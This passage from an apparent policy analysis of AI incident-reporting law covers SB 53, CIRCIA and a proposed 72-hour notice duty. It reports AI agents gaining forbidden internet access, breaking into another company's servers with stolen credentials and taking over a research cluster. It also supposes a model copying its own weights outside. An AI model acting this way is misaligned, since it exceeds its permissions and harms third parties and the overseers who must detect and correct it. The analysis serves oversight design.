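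For escapes, Arnold and Llerena's questions are more useful. They cover how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the model had, which safeguards the developer had removed, how long the escape went unnoticed, and whether anything similar had happened before. The last question would have mattered in July 2026, because OpenAI's first announcement did not mention the earlier warning signs.

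Detailed answers would also help an attacker. Croxton and colleagues would require as little information as possible and guarantee that only government agencies saw sensitive technical details. Ortega would keep the first notice brief, then give the agency access to the model and the developer's documents. Officials could inspect the most sensitive evidence at the developer's premises without keeping a copy. Information could still leak, but the government wouldn't be collecting every developer's weaknesses in one database. Companies have already raised fears about such a database under CIRCIA.

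### Reforms under way in 2026

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

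The model-failure case fits this definition well, so the amendment would have covered the attack OpenAI had already disclosed. The word "could" seems to include near misses. The stolen-weights case does not fit, because a human thief takes the developer's own information. The AI-run intrusion case does not fit either if the amendment applies only to models still in development. Even the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July would not fit unless it endangered someone else's data.

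The request for compulsory monitoring may matter more than the definition, because a developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, warned that the expense could create a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". If the amendment kept SB 53's revenue cutoff of $500 million for large developers, it would spare most start-ups, at least at first.

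OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether changes could pass in time, and it remains unclear whether legislators took it up. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that in September Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake. The law requires the state to revisit it every year, so legislators will have other chances to change it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will matter elsewhere too. New York and Illinois have already copied California's definition.

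The White House has its own unpublished framework for overseeing the most powerful models. People who had seen it told Axios it contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release (Axios' *Scoop*). The White House showed industry representatives the final text in early August but did not let them copy it, so these accounts rely partly on memory. They also concern only public reporting and leave open whether companies might report confidentially. The sources said the framework also did not settle which models count as frontier models, a definition that a duty to report would need.

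Congress had not passed a law on AI incident reporting by September. In 2024, members introduced bills to create or explore voluntary reporting systems at NIST, but these lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. One of them, Senators Warner and Tillis's Secure AI Act, would have expanded public databases of software flaws to include AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats and told agencies to consider AI when they respond to cyber incidents, but neither step requires developers to report anything.

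### A two-stage duty, as an illustration

The following draft is an illustration. It combines Arnold and Llerena's trigger with the staged reports that several of the studies favour.

1. The duty applies to any developer above California's training threshold, for released and unreleased models alike.
2. The developer must send a short notice within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting one of two things. The first is that someone without permission has copied the unpublished weights of a frontier model, or gained the access needed to copy them. The second is that a model has acted outside its permitted environment and either entered another organisation's systems or taken control of accounts or machines.
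3. The notice names the model and says when the developer noticed, whether the incident is continuing and who else may be affected. It does not have to explain the cause.
4. Lesser departures, such as a model opening a forbidden web page, go into a monthly list.
5. A full report follows within 30 days of the notice. It covers the cause, the time taken to detect the incident, earlier warning signs, failed safeguards and whom the developer has warned. If the suspicion was wrong, the developer explains why and the matter closes.
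6. The report gets the same legal protections as a report under CIRCIA.

The 72-hour deadline matches those in CIRCIA and the New York and Illinois laws, so a developer could use one internal procedure for all of them. Ortega's 24-hour deadline would be better if the agency had staff ready to act that quickly, for example by warning a company that was still under attack by a model.

Suppose that in the stolen-weights case, the developer's security team finds an unauthorized login on the server that holds its best model, and a large transfer out of the network, on a Monday morning. The team cannot yet tell what was taken, but the developer must send the notice by Thursday morning. Three weeks later, the developer finds that the transfer matches the size of the weights file and that the thief used an engineer's password, and it includes both findings in the full report. Nobody has had to decide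 whether the loss was material to investors or substantial under CIRCIA, and the agency has had weeks to warn other developers about the method.

In the model-failure case, an alert on Monday shows the model using stolen credentials on another company's server. The notice names that company so the agency can check that someone has told the company. For this notice, the developer does not have to establish whether the model was deceptive or acted "without lawful authority". If the developer finds the answers within the month, it includes them in the full report.

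The agency would have learned from the monthly list by early June 2026 that OpenAI's agents were getting forbidden internet access, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. However, an official might not have recognized that the access was important.

The draft does not cover the AI-run intrusion case, because the criminal is a customer using the model through its normal service, the weights are safe, and the model has not left the environment its developer permits. Covering it would require a third ground for a notice, such as reasonable suspicion that a customer has used the model to break into an identifiable organisation. The EU's Code of Practice already has a similar provision. A notice on this ground would reveal something about the customer's prompts, so the law would need to specify what the developer may share. It would also need to exclude failed attempts, so that developers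 do not have to report every amateur who asks for help with a password.

Even with that addition, the draft would not cover the theft of research secrets from OpenAI's forum in 2023 or of Google's designs for its AI data centres, because neither involved weights. It would also not cover distillation or a criminal's use of an open-weight model on a private computer. Undetected thefts would also go unreported.

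The phrase "permitted environment" also makes the rule easy to evade, because the developer decides what to permit. A developer that gave its agents free use of the internet could say that a model which broke into a company's systems had never left its permitted environment. The law could close this gap by including any entry to a system without its owner's permission. That still wouldn't cover an agent that used its legitimate access to email to send the police a false report.

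A reporting duty could also lead developers to test less. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company benefits from doing a poor one or none. The draft reduces this incentive by covering training and everyday internal use as well as tests, and by not requiring reports of escape attempts that the test environment stops. But a developer that monitored its models less closely would suspect fewer incidents and so report fewer. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a minimum standard for monitoring, which is the strongest argument for that part of OpenAI's request.

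### Amending cyber law or writing a separate AI law

Amending cyber law would probably be a quicker way to cover stolen weights. CISA could say in its final rule, or in later guidance, that the theft of an unpublished frontier model is a substantial loss of confidentiality. The EU could add frontier developers to the digital businesses that must report stolen trade secrets. Cyber agencies already know how to investigate a break-in and warn other likely targets, and a group that steals from one developer may well try others. Gailmard and colleagues generally favour extending existing systems over building parallel ones. Companies would welcome that, since, according to Wei and Heim, 22 US federal agencies already impose at least 45 cyber reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

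Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Position* that adapting existing cyber reporting to AI security is "doomed to fail". Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually share the relevant code so that others can check it, but a developer often can't let outsiders reproduce an attack on its model without revealing the model or its data. Many attacks also work on whole classes of models, so they fit badly into catalogues that list flaws product by product. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to oversee AI security reporting.

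Their argument is persuasive for attacks that manipulate a model, such as poisoning its training data, but much weaker for the theft of a file copied from a server. To investigate that theft, an agency needs the login records, the stolen password and the address that received the data. It doesn't need to run the model, though it would need advice on how dangerous the model was.

Cyber law is a poor fit for the other two test cases. CIRCIA covers only incidents that a company itself experiences and that have an actual impact, and CISA can't change that by regulation. Congress would have to amend the statute to make a developer report a customer's crime or a model's escape that did the developer no harm, which would amount to adding an AI-specific duty to a cyber law. A separate law could define covered companies by the models they train, include unreleased models, and require companies to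 report a model's abilities.

The weakness of a separate AI law is that the office receiving the reports may not be equipped to handle them. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million for 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues, and state offices often have less expertise. A new agency might have staff who understand the model but nobody available at night to trace an intruder.

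It makes sense to put stolen weights under cyber law, and escapes and criminal misuse under an AI law, with a single place to report them all. The US Coast Guard runs a centre like this for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, which passes each company's report to the right agency. With a similar centre for AI incidents, a developer whose model had just copied its own weights to an outside server could send one notice without first deciding whether the incident was a theft or an escape.
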